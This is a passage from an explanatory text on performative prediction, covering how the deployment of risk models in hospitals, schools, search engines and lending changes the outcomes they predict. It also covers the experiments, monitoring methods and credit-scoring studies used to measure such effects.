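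Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the old policy treated everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only one of the two groups. In this case, the direction of the change is informative if we know the old policy.

| Old policy | New policy | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | Harmful | Beneficial |
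| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table works because only one group's treatment changes. If the gap between the groups widens, either the group with the better prognosis has improved or the other has got worse, and comparing the two policies shows which. If we count a higher interest rate as a treatment, the last row also fits a lender that starts charging risky borrowers more. Their defaults rise, the model separates them more sharply from safe borrowers, and its AUC improves.

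The table does not include the model's accuracy on historical data. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that even excellent results on past patients, including patients from other hospitals, do not guarantee that acting on a model will help. In their simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. They do not recommend using the table to approve new models. It can show afterwards whether a model did harm, but ordinary drift could also change the AUC, and a randomised trial would be better evidence.

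In the same simple setting, as the first section explained, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no group's outcomes. A model that starts out calibrated must therefore lose its calibration if its warnings lead to effective help. But a model that is calibrated only after deployment may have had a large effect. The stable hospital model's prediction of 20% is correct for the patients it now scores, but it would have been wrong before any model existed, when the same patients' risk was 30%.

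A decision can also change one outcome and hide another. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model for allocating ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors withhold ECMO from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, who might include people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Survival in that group may then fall further, which seems to confirm the prediction. ECMO may also improve enough to save some of these patients, but nobody would find out because none of them receive it.

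The record can mislead even when the decision does not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes transformative prophecies, which change the outcome, from operative ones, which change only how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw life support from two patients because a model predicts they will die. One would have recovered with continued support, and the other would have died anyway. Both die after the withdrawal, and both predictions count as correct.

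## Experiments and monitoring after deployment

Records collected before a model is used can't show how people will respond to it, so an organisation has to use the model on some people to find out. If it chooses them at random, any later difference between them and everyone else comes from either chance or whatever was randomised, so the experiment's design determines which effects the organisation can measure.

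| Design | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Randomise the score | The effect of a score on the outcome, through whatever staff do with it |
| Randomise the action, such as an interest rate or a follow-up visit | The effect of the action, and how well a model predicts outcomes under each action |
| Keep an unscored group | The effect of using the model at all, and the risk people face without it |
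| Compare people just either side of a cut-off | The effect of the label on people near the cut-off |
| Randomise whole offices or regions | The effect of the model, including people's responses to one another within each region |

Lenders that approve some applicants at random, and benefits agencies that review some claims at random, are randomising the action.

Randomising a score and randomising an action can give very different results. Suppose a hospital flags some patients as high-risk, nurses phone 40% of those patients and nobody else, and a call lowers the risk of readmission by ten percentage points. Randomising the flag would show a four-point reduction, while randomising the calls would show a ten-point reduction. The hospital needs the four-point figure to decide whether to keep the model, and the ten-point figure to decide whether to hire more nurses.

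### Testing with random predictions

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for outcome performativity that an organisation can run before it has trained a model:

1. For each person, toss a fair coin and issue a prediction of 0 or 1, ignoring the person's features.
2. Let staff act on the prediction as they normally would, and record the outcome.
3. Compare the outcomes of the two groups with a chi-squared test, and conclude that predictions affect outcomes if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

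Random assignment matters because a real model gives different predictions to different kinds of people. Borrowers it labels risky would default more often than others even if nobody acted on the label.

Let α₀ and α₁ be the shares of people who have the outcome after a prediction of 0 and of 1. The number of people needed in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where 3.841 is the value that the chi-squared statistic must reach for significance at the 5% level. For outcome rates of 10% and 12%, N is about 1,880.

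A test with this many people would miss the effect about half the time, although Gower-Winter and Krempl present the number as the minimum for reliable detection. They derive the formula by putting the average counts into the test statistic and setting the result equal to 3.841. In a real experiment, the observed difference will fall below two points about half the time by chance, and the test will then miss the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power), a standard calculation replaces 3.841 with about 7.85 and gives about 3,840 people per group.

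| Outcome rates | People per group by the formula | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 100 | 200 |
| 10% and 12% | 1,880 | 3,840 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,220 | 14,750 |

Halving the difference a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations of outcome rates that a given budget can't tell apart "regions of indistinguishability". They suggest that if an effect is that subtle and a larger test would be too costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model at all unless some other method can detect the effect. An effect too small for a test to detect can still matter, since a difference of two percentage points in the default rate among 100,000 borrowers is 2,000 defaults.

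The researchers knew of no dataset built to study outcome performativity, so they tried their test on records from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion website that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of its page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The test found that position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but found no sign of an effect in the women's data (p = 0.87). The effect for men was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records.

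A positive result is more informative than a negative one, because the test compares only overall outcome rates. If a high-risk label made half of borrowers more likely to default and the other half less likely, the rates could match and the test would miss both effects. The test also can't detect people changing their features to get a better label, because a coin flip decides the label whatever their features are.

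### What random predictions cost the people tested

In the example with rates of 10% and 12%, a test with 80% power gives the worse prediction to 3,840 people, and about 77 of them have a bad outcome that the better prediction would have prevented. In medicine, a random prediction could lead doctors to give only palliative care to a patient who would otherwise have survived. Few ethics committees would allow that. Assigning predictions by a fair coin is also the crudest way to randomise.

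An experiment can instead keep the usual decision for most people. If 90% are randomly assigned the recommended action and 10% the other, matching the precision of an even split takes about 2.8 times as many people, roughly 21,300 instead of 7,680. But only about 2,130 people get an action that staff would not have recommended, compared with 3,840 in an even split. An organisation can also randomise only the cases where staff are unsure, or hold a lottery when there isn't enough help for everyone eligible.

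Declining to test can also cause harm. If a label raises the risk from 10% to 12%, an organisation that never finds out will keep applying it. Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that testing before deployment may be more ethical than discovering the effect afterwards. That seems right when the possible harm is modest and reversible, such as a slightly higher interest rate, but wrong when people could be denied treatment.

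### A dropout warning system in Wisconsin

An organisation that already acts on a cut-off can estimate the effect of its labels without randomising. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) did this for Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The state's education department ran the system from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. The system used over 40 features to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, then labelled the student low, moderate or high risk.

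The labels sorted students well. Among about 215,000 eighth-graders, nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and under 70% at high risk. The AUC was 0.80, down from 0.86 in an early estimate. The drop could mean that the warnings led to effective help, or just that the early estimate was too high. The scores greatly underestimated students' chances of graduating. White students with an actual graduation rate of 80% had scores of around 35%, while non-White students with the same rate had scores nearer 60%, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first.

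Perdomo and colleagues used the regression discontinuity design described earlier to test whether the labels affected graduation. The department added a margin of about 0.03 to each score and labelled the student high-risk if the total was below 0.785, so the cut-off was a score of about 0.755. The researchers fitted a line to graduation rates on each side of the cut-off, using only students within 0.01 of it, and measured the gap between the lines at that point. They did the same at the boundary between low and moderate risk.

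| Change of label | Students near the cut-off | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

Farina and Perdomo cite the jump in graduation from this study as an example of a discontinuous response, but chance could explain it. If real, the effect would be large, about equal to the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Only 1,888 of the 215,000 students in the data set were near the cut-off. By a rough calculation, the study would have needed about four times as many students there to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.8 points.

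The evidence that the predictions are accurate is much stronger than the evidence that they are useful. Even accurate predictions may not be useful if a school has no help to offer or already knows which students are struggling. The department advised schools to start with high-risk students, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the department didn't prescribe what to do for them or systematically record what schools did. If the labels had no effect, evaluators can't tell from the data whether schools did nothing or did things that failed.

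Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers argue that choosing students only by the characteristics of their schools and districts would have raised graduation at least as much as using individual scores, for any effect in the range they estimated. They assume that help works equally well for everyone who isn't already very likely to graduate.

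The Wisconsin estimates apply only to students near a cut-off, and extra help might do more or less for those with a 40% chance of graduating. A threshold design also fails if people can choose which side of the cut-off they fall on. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025), which adapts the method to medical models, assumes that neither patients nor clinicians can do so. Eighth-graders probably couldn't choose their side, but a benefit claimant who learns the cut-off might change an answer to stay just under it. Claimants just above and just below the cut-off would then differ in what they knew and how willing they were to act on it.

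### Responses that appear only at full rollout

All the comparisons of individuals so far assume no interference, meaning that one person's outcome doesn't depend on how the organisation treats anyone else. When that assumption fails, even a well-run experiment can misestimate the effect of a full rollout.

A lender might score a random 5% of applicants with a candidate model and the rest with the incumbent. Applicants fill in the same form and don't know which model will score them, so the two groups' features differ only by chance. The experiment can't detect strategic adaptation to the candidate, because nobody has a reason to adapt to it yet. In the earlier example of a feature that people can game, the model with a weight of 1 would have a loss near 0 in such a pilot and a loss of 1 once everyone knew about the model.

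Competition for limited help can instead make an experiment overstate the benefit of labels. Suppose that 75% of a school's at-risk students would graduate without any labels. The school randomly labels half of them high-risk, and its counsellors shift their time to that half. Graduation rises to 80% among the labelled students and falls to 70% among the others. Comparing the two groups suggests a gain of ten percentage points, though the same number of students graduate as would have without labels.

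A model that updates itself creates another link between people, because the outcomes of past patients change the model or its cut-off, and so change how doctors treat later patients. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* describes this problem and proposes an analysis that accounts for the risks on which each treatment decision was based, so that it again compares similar patients near a cut-off.

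The usual remedy for interference is to randomise whole groups, such as offices, schools or regions, so that people who affect one another all get the same model. The drawback is that people in a group resemble one another, so each adds less information. With m people per group and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of people in the same group, the required number of people grows by a factor of

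1 + (m − 1)ρ

For offices with 500 applicants each and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 6. Detecting the difference between 10% and 12% would then take about 23,000 people in each arm instead of 3,840, or 46 offices using each model.

Perdomo and colleagues describe two trials of this kind. In 2014 the US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 schools, with roughly 38,000 students in total, to adopt an early warning system. A year later those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Unlike the threshold study, these trials measure the effect of having a warning system at all, but they were too short to show much about graduation.

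Group randomisation works only if people's responses to the model stay within their group. Randomising by region suits a lender whose customers use local branches, but it suits an online lender less well because a forum post about the new model can reach applicants in every region.

### Measuring how far a search engine can move its users

An experiment can also put a number on performative power, the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define it for a set of possible actions, such as changes to a ranking algorithm. Let z(u) be the data of user u at present and z_f(u) the data of the same user if the firm took action f. Performative power is

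P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where dist is whatever measure of distance suits the question. Because P is the effect of the most powerful action available, the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound on it. An investigator therefore doesn't have to find the strongest action, or to know why users respond.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how the arrangement of web search results affects what people click. Their example was the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results page each time a participant searched. This took about 40 milliseconds, and participants who repeated a search saw the same arrangement again. From September 2023 to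 January 2024, 85 people using the extension made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

| Change to the page | Effect on clicks on Google's top result |
|---|---|
| Swap it with the second result | Falls from 43% to 24% of clicks |
| Swap it with the third result | Falls by 27 percentage points |
| Swap it with the second result and show ads and shopping boxes above | Loses 66% of its clicks |

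The last row covers only searches where Google would naturally show a shopping box, about 3% of the total, and compares the page with one that has no swap, ads or boxes.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tried were close to performatively stable. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks would find support for almost any order it chose. However, the researchers also found signs that Google's order reflected relevance better than the alternatives.

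A rough calculation for a rival shopping site turns clicks into an estimate of market power. If 80% of the site's search traffic comes from Google, 70% of this arrives while the site is among the top two results, and demotion removes 0.8 × 66% of those clicks, then Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. The 66% is from the experiment, but the other inputs are assumptions.

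The experiment relies on one search not affecting another. If people noticed that their results were worse, they might scroll further on every search, including the unaltered ones. The European Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because users reacted to the lower quality. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small for this reason, and early testers gave no sign of noticing them. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, so the sample doesn't represent all users. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in the UK.

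Researchers could do this without Google's help because the results page passes through the user's browser. Outsiders can't alter a bank's or benefits agency's decisions in the same way.

### How large an unscored group should be

An organisation that leaves a group unscored keeps a lasting record of what happens without its model. In the earlier hospital example, where refitting the model led to the extra care being stopped, unscored patients would still have a 30% risk of emergency admission, so a model fitted to their records would keep predicting that risk.

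To estimate a 30% risk of admission to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about 900 unscored patients. Since each misses care that would have cut the risk by 15 points, about 135 more of them are admitted than if they had been scored. Estimating the risk to within one point takes about 8,100 unscored patients and leads to about 1,200 extra admissions.

The right size for the unscored group also depends on how many other people benefit. Suppose the hospital refits its model on n unscored patients and then uses it for the rest of a population of 100,000, and that errors in the model cause 6/n extra admissions per scored patient. Doubling the unscored group then halves the harm per scored patient.

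| Unscored patients | Extra admissions in the group | Extra admissions from model errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75 | 1,194 | 1,269 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 294 | 594 |
| 8,000 | 1,200 | 69 | 1,269 |

The total is lowest with about 2,000 unscored patients, or 2% of the population. Under these assumptions, the best number of unscored patients grows with the square root of the population, so a hospital system four times as large would need twice as many, or 1% of its population. The figure of 6 is invented, and a real hospital would have to estimate it from how quickly its model improves with more data. It would also need new unscored patients as its patient population changed.

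An unscored group won't show every effect of the model. People in it didn't know they would go unscored, so they may already have changed their features to suit the model. Staff who regularly see scores may also come to judge unscored people the way the model would score them. The group is therefore good for measuring how decisions affect outcomes, but it gives a poor estimate of what the population would look like if the model had never existed.

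### Loosening a cut-off in stages

A staged rollout limits the harm that a wrong guess about people's responses can do. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, give a procedure for this with a statistical guarantee. The organisation starts with a cut-off so strict that it can cause no loss, collects data, loosens the cut-off as far as it safely can, and repeats. At each stage it picks the loosest cut-off for which

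loss at the new cut-off on the current data + c + τ × (change in the cut-off) ≤ α

Here α is the highest acceptable loss and c is a margin for sampling error. The last term on the left allows for people's response to the change. If τ is larger than the true sensitivity of losses to the cut-off, the loss stays below α at every stage with a probability the organisation chooses in advance. The procedure stops when the next step would be too small to matter.

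Suppose a lender wants no more than 5% of all applications to end in default. If it accepts applicants with a predicted risk of up to u, defaults amount to 0.1u of applications. Let c be 0.01 and τ be 0.1, and suppose applicants don't respond to the cut-off.

| Stage | Highest predicted risk accepted | Defaults as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 3% |
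| 3 | 35% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 3.75% |

The cut-off approaches 40%, the level a lender would have chosen immediately if it had known there was no response. Allowing for a response delays the lender but doesn't change the final cut-off, because each round of fresh data replaces the previous guess. If the lender waits a year at each stage to see who defaults, the four stages take about four years.

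Li and colleagues acknowledge that the true sensitivity is usually unknown and suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a high enough τ. If τ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Selective labels cause a further problem in lending, because the procedure requires knowing what losses a looser cut-off would cause among people the current one refuses. At the start the lender has approved nobody and seen no repayments, so it would have to approve some applicants at random to begin.

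### Separating the model's effect from ordinary drift

Once a model is in full use, most organisations monitor it by comparing new data with old. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes doing this with formal hypothesis tests, one set for changes in the mix of patients and another for a decline in the model's performance. These tests limit false alarms, but they don't show whether the model caused the change.

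Running the old and new models at the same time can separate the new model's effect from that of other changes. In the first section's example, defaults rose from 5% to 7% in the year after a launch while the economy weakened. Suppose the lender had kept the old model in a randomly chosen half of its regions, and defaults there rose from 5% to 6.2%. The economy would then account for about 1.2 points of the rise and the new model for about 0.8, though chance differences between regions could shift these estimates. The 0.8 points are the new model's effect in a weak economy, and the effect might be smaller in a strong one.

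An organisation with only one region can vary its predictions over time instead. Gower-Winter and Krempl built their test on earlier work that used such interventions to detect feedback loops. For example, a website could choose at random each week which half of its products to promote. If demand changes with the promotions, the promotions are affecting it, because ordinary drift does not depend on the random schedule. This method suits responses that take hours or days. Borrowers who take months to learn about a model would respond to a mixture of both versions.

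How soon an organisation can detect drift depends on what the model changes. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a triage system that changes patients' arrival times. This shifts the features but not the link between symptoms and illness, and the hospital can see the shift as soon as patients arrive. When a warning leads to care that prevents a readmission, the link between features and outcome changes, and the hospital can see this only once outcomes are known. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* notes that outcomes are often late, expensive to collect or missing.

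### Monitoring when treatment hides the risk

Because care changes the outcomes of the patients a model flags, a hospital might monitor the model only on untreated patients, who mostly have low scores. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, show that overall measures such as the AUC can then raise false alarms or miss real failures. They propose checking calibration at each level of predicted risk instead. Fewer high-risk patients remain untreated, but the hospital can still check whether about 40% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the predicted outcome.

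Tracking outcomes among untreated patients works if treatment decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts. It can also work if doctors act on something unrecorded, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 20% really have that risk, but doctors spot and treat the sickest, so only 14% of the untreated patients have the outcome. If the true risk rises to 28% and the bias stays at six points, the untreated rate rises to 22%. That rate understates the risk but still shows the full eight-point increase. If doctors instead come to trust the model and stop using their own judgement, the untreated rate could rise from 14% to 20% with no change in risk, and the hospital would get a false alarm.

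Feng and colleagues track calibration with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from factory quality control. In a simple version for patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the hospital adds 0.8 to a running total for each patient who has the outcome and subtracts 0.2 for each who does not. The total stays roughly level while the true risk is 20%, and rises by an average of 0.08 per patient if the risk increases to 28%. An alarm sounds when the total has risen by more than a set limit since any earlier point. They applied their version to a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The alarm sounded during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the model unchanged, but the model stayed well calibrated when they retrained it continually.

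In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) asked whether randomising treatment would make monitoring faster. They simulated a readmission model whose high scores lead doctors to book a follow-up appointment. They compared three things a hospital could monitor: the average accuracy of the model's yes-or-no predictions, their accuracy within particular patient groups, and whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group. They monitored each using records of doctors' ordinary decisions, and then using records from a trial that randomised the appointments, with odds favouring the model's advice.

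A method that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. It detected that change quickly mainly because the model had looked worse from the day the hospital deployed it. Of the methods that accounted for treatment, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect a real decline.

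Randomising follow-up appointments helped only in some cases. It sped up detection when risk changed among patients with appointments, because the trial gave appointments to more people than doctors normally would. For the same reason, it slowed detection when risk changed among patients without them. It made little difference to the check on extreme predictions, and Feng and colleagues consider running that check on ordinary records a reasonable choice for this model. But in their simulations, doctors relied only on recorded information. If doctors also act on what they notice at the bedside, ordinary records can give misleading results, while randomised records still give a valid test.

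## Credit scoring

In the standard lending example, a bank predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. Few studies have tested this on real borrowers. The clearest case of a scoring model failing because people changed their behaviour involves lenders rather than borrowers, in the American mortgage market before the 2007 crisis.

### When lenders stop looking

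A model that predicts loan defaults uses hard information, which an outsider can check, such as a credit score or the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house. Loan officers may also collect soft information, which they can't prove to anyone else. An officer might notice that an applicant's job looks insecure, or suspect that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Soft information never enters the model, but it affects who gets a loan and therefore whose outcomes the lender records.

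Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty of them have a 10% chance of default and 20 have a 50% chance. If loan officers identify the riskier 20 and refuse them, 10% of the borrowers with that score default. If the officers stop screening applicants and approve everyone, 18% default. A model fitted to the earlier loans would still predict 10%, and it would have passed a test on held-out records from that time.

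Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that this happened with subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit histories. The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized, meaning sold to investors who then bore the losses, rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Investors won't pay more for a loan because of soft information, which they can't check, so a lender that plans to sell the loan has little reason to spend money collecting that information. The percentages come from the 2009 version of the paper, not the final version published in 2015.

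Interest rates fit this account. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates on new subprime loans. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had come to rely much more on these two measures. Rates among borrowers with the same score also converged, fastest at low scores, where soft information should matter most.

To test the effect on predictions, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to loans issued from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict which loans issued from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years. The model predicted too few defaults in every year. Among loans issued in 2004, for example, 13.9% defaulted, while the model had predicted about 6.1%. The table shows the shortfall for loans issued in 2005 and 2006, in percentage points.

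| Year of loans | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted to all earlier years | Refitted model that includes house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The model in the last column uses the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no lender could have known. Falling prices therefore explain much of the error for these loans, but not all of it. They don't explain the errors for loans from 2001 to 2004, because national prices did not fall in the two years after those loans.

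Rajan and colleagues also ran a placebo test within the early period, when lenders' incentives had changed less. Among loans with little documentation of income or assets, they used loans from 1997 and 1998 to predict defaults on 1999 loans, and loans from 1997 to 1999 to predict defaults on 2000 loans. The average error was not significantly different from zero. For loans issued from 2003 onwards, the errors were larger when borrowers had provided little documentation. The argument predicts this difference, because soft information matters more when a borrower hasn't proved their income.

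However, the data contain only loans that lenders sold, and they don't show how much of their business individual lenders securitized. The study therefore relies mainly on comparing years, and other things changed over the same period.

This is the Lucas critique applied to a scoring model, since the coefficients linking credit scores to default held only under the lending arrangements of the late 1990s. It is only partly a case of performative prediction, because the growth of securitization set off the change, not the launch of a new model. Models did contribute, because investors valued loans using hard information alone, which made soft information worthless to a lender that planned to sell. The final version of the study adds that lenders had an incentive to issue loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when other facts were unfavorable, which is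 strategic adaptation by the lender instead of the applicant.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitization is the whole explanation. They studied mortgages issued from 2004 to 2016, including loans that lenders kept, and tested models on loans from periods outside the training data. Logistic regressions could be very inaccurate, and so could random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The failures continued after 2008, when the private securitization that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared.

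Kiefer and Mayock attribute these failures to changes in the economy and in how borrowers' features relate to later events, such as a fall in the value of their house. This is mostly what earlier sections called ordinary drift, and it probably explains part of the subprime errors too. It could explain all of them only if it affected borrowers with little paperwork more than it affected fully documented borrowers, who lived in much the same areas.

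### Random interest rates in South Africa

A lender can test whether high interest rates cause default by randomizing the rates it offers. But a high rate may also put off safe borrowers, so the people who accept it may be riskier to begin with. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated these two effects in an experiment with a South African lender that made small, short-term loans, typically at about 200% a year.

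In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records and offered each a randomly chosen interest rate, and 4,348 took out a loan. In 41% of cases, the actual rate was lower than the one in the letter, which the lender revealed only after approving the loan. It also promised 47% of clients, again at random, the same low rate on any further loans over the next year if they kept up their repayments. People who had accepted the same offer therefore faced different terms, and any systematic difference in their defaults came from those terms.

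The effects in the table are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Measure of default | Average | Each point off the monthly rate | Promise of cheap future loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of debt past due | 9% | −0.5 (0.3) | −1.9 (1.0) |
| Share of months in arrears | 22% | −0.6 (0.3) | −2.8 (1.1) |
| Loans in collection | 12% | −0.1 (0.5) | −2.5 (1.2) |

The third column is the closest test of the standard story. All three estimates have the sign it predicts, but only the one for months in arrears is even marginally significant. The estimates are more imprecise than small. The average discount was 3.5 points a month. If the estimate for months in arrears is right, a cut of that size would reduce them by about two percentage points. The experiment gives weak support to the idea that a higher rate causes default, and it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter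 to a lender.

Other loans might show a stronger effect. The median loan was 1,000 rand (about $150), roughly a third of a typical borrower's monthly income, and most loans lasted four months. Cutting the monthly rate by 3.5 points saved such a borrower at most 35 rand a month, or about 1% of income. A rate change on a mortgage can affect a much larger share of income. The clients had also repaid well before, and the experiment only lowered their rates. Loan officers presented the lower rate as simply the computer's output, so the study doesn't test how people react to learning that a lender considers them risky.

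The promise of cheap future loans had a clearer effect, cutting default by 13% to 21% of its average level. Karlan and Zinman interpret this as moral hazard, meaning that borrowers put less effort into repaying when they have less to lose. The result suggests another way a score could become self-fulfilling. If a lender offers cheap future credit only to people with good scores, those people have an extra reason to repay that people with bad scores lack. To predict defaults under a new model, the lender would then have to know both the price of the current loan and what borrowers expect their next one to cost.

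The randomized letters also tested whether higher offered interest rates attract riskier people. The estimates are consistent with this but never statistically significant. Mahrous and Di Pietro add that the loan itself, at any interest rate, could raise or lower the risk of default, because it gives the borrower cash but also more debt.

### Borrowers who saw their scores

Borrowers who learn their credit score may respond to it directly, even if their loan terms don't change. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) tested this in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* with 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student-loan company. In June 2015 the company began showing customers their FICO score, which American lenders commonly use, on its website. It randomly chose about 90% of these borrowers to receive emails saying that the score was available. The rest received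 no emails but could still log in to see it.

After a year, 17.5% of the borrowers who got no emails had recently been at least 30 days late with a payment. The rate was 0.7 percentage points lower among those who got emails. Their scores were also 0.7 points higher on average, against a typical score of 676.

The emails raised the share of people who looked at their score by only about eight percentage points, so the effect on those who looked because of an email may have been much larger than the average effect on everyone emailed. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that looking made these people nine percentage points less likely to pay late and raised their scores by eight points. These estimates assume that the emails worked only by getting people to look. An email about credit might also have reminded someone to pay a bill, although the researchers found no sign that the wording of the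 emails or further reminders mattered.

Late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points among the tenth of borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638, and by an average of 0.4 points among the rest of the sample. By the end of the second year, the effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant, but most of the gain in scores remained.

These results run against the standard account. Among the 3,511 borrowers who completed a survey, those who had received emails were less likely to overestimate their score. If people pay on time because they discover that their score is worse than they thought, a prediction of high risk becomes less likely to come true when borrowers see it. But the experiment varied whether people knew their scores, not what the scores were or what interest they paid. This study and the South African one don't contradict each other, because a low score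 could prompt a borrower to try harder while the higher rate that comes with it makes repayment more difficult.

For a lender testing a candidate model, the decision to show people their scores is part of deployment. Paying on time improves a borrower's later scores, but it is also the behaviour the score is meant to predict, so at least some of the change was real improvement and not gaming. The average effect was small. It would matter more to a lender with many customers near a score of 620, a common cut-off for subprime loans, because the emails raised the share of borrowers above 620 by about 0.4 percentage points.

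### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders have long tried to infer whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. Each method uses an assumption in place of the missing repayment records.

| Method | What the lender assumes |
|---|---|
| Label every refused applicant a defaulter | None of them would have repaid |
| Hard cut-off | A model fitted to approved borrowers is right about refused ones, and everyone above a chosen risk would default |
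| Parceling | Refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with similar scores, by an amount the lender chooses |
| Reweighting | Approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants can stand in for them |
| Heckman model | Statistical equations can capture how unrecorded facts affect both approval and default |

In parceling, for example, a lender might see that 20% of approved borrowers in a score range default, guess that refused applicants in the same range are 1.5 times as risky, and randomly label 30% of them as defaulters. The lender can't check the 1.5 figure against its own records.

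The only direct check is to lend to some people the model would refuse. Kozodoi and colleagues used data from Monedo, an online lender in Spain that did this with small loans. Along with about 39,600 ordinary approvals and 18,000 refusals, the data include 1,967 applications that Monedo approved at random. Of the ordinary borrowers, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of those approved at random. Monedo historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants, so these figures imply that roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted. Labelling them all as defaulters would then be wrong for 16% to 27%.

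The researchers used the random loans to find out how accurately a lender could have judged a model without those loans. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error of each way of estimating the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people, and the default rate the lender would have if it approved only the 20% to 40% of applicants that the model rates safest.

| Evaluation method | Error in AUC | Error in default rate, in percentage points |
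|---|---|---|
| Use approved borrowers only | 0.123 | 3.6 |
| Reweight approved borrowers | 0.128 | 3.2 |
| Combine reweighting with predicted losses (doubly robust) | Not available | 11.7 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 |

The usual test on approved borrowers misjudged the AUC by about a quarter of the range between guessing and a perfect ranking. The default rate was about 24%, and misestimating it by 3.6 percentage points could turn an expected profit into a loss. Much larger errors are possible. In a simulation where Kozodoi and colleagues knew every outcome, testing a model on approved borrowers gave an estimated default rate of 1.4%, when the true rate was 21%.

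Bayesian evaluation, their own proposal, works as follows:

1. Take each refused applicant's probability of default from an earlier scoring model.
2. Draw a random outcome for the applicant using that probability.
3. Measure the candidate's performance on approved and refused applicants together.
4. Repeat with new random draws and average the results.

The method depends on the earlier model being roughly right about people whose outcomes nobody saw. In simulations, it did better than ignoring refused applicants even when the researchers badly corrupted the earlier model's scores. It became less accurate when staff overrode the model using facts missing from the records, but it still outperformed the alternatives.

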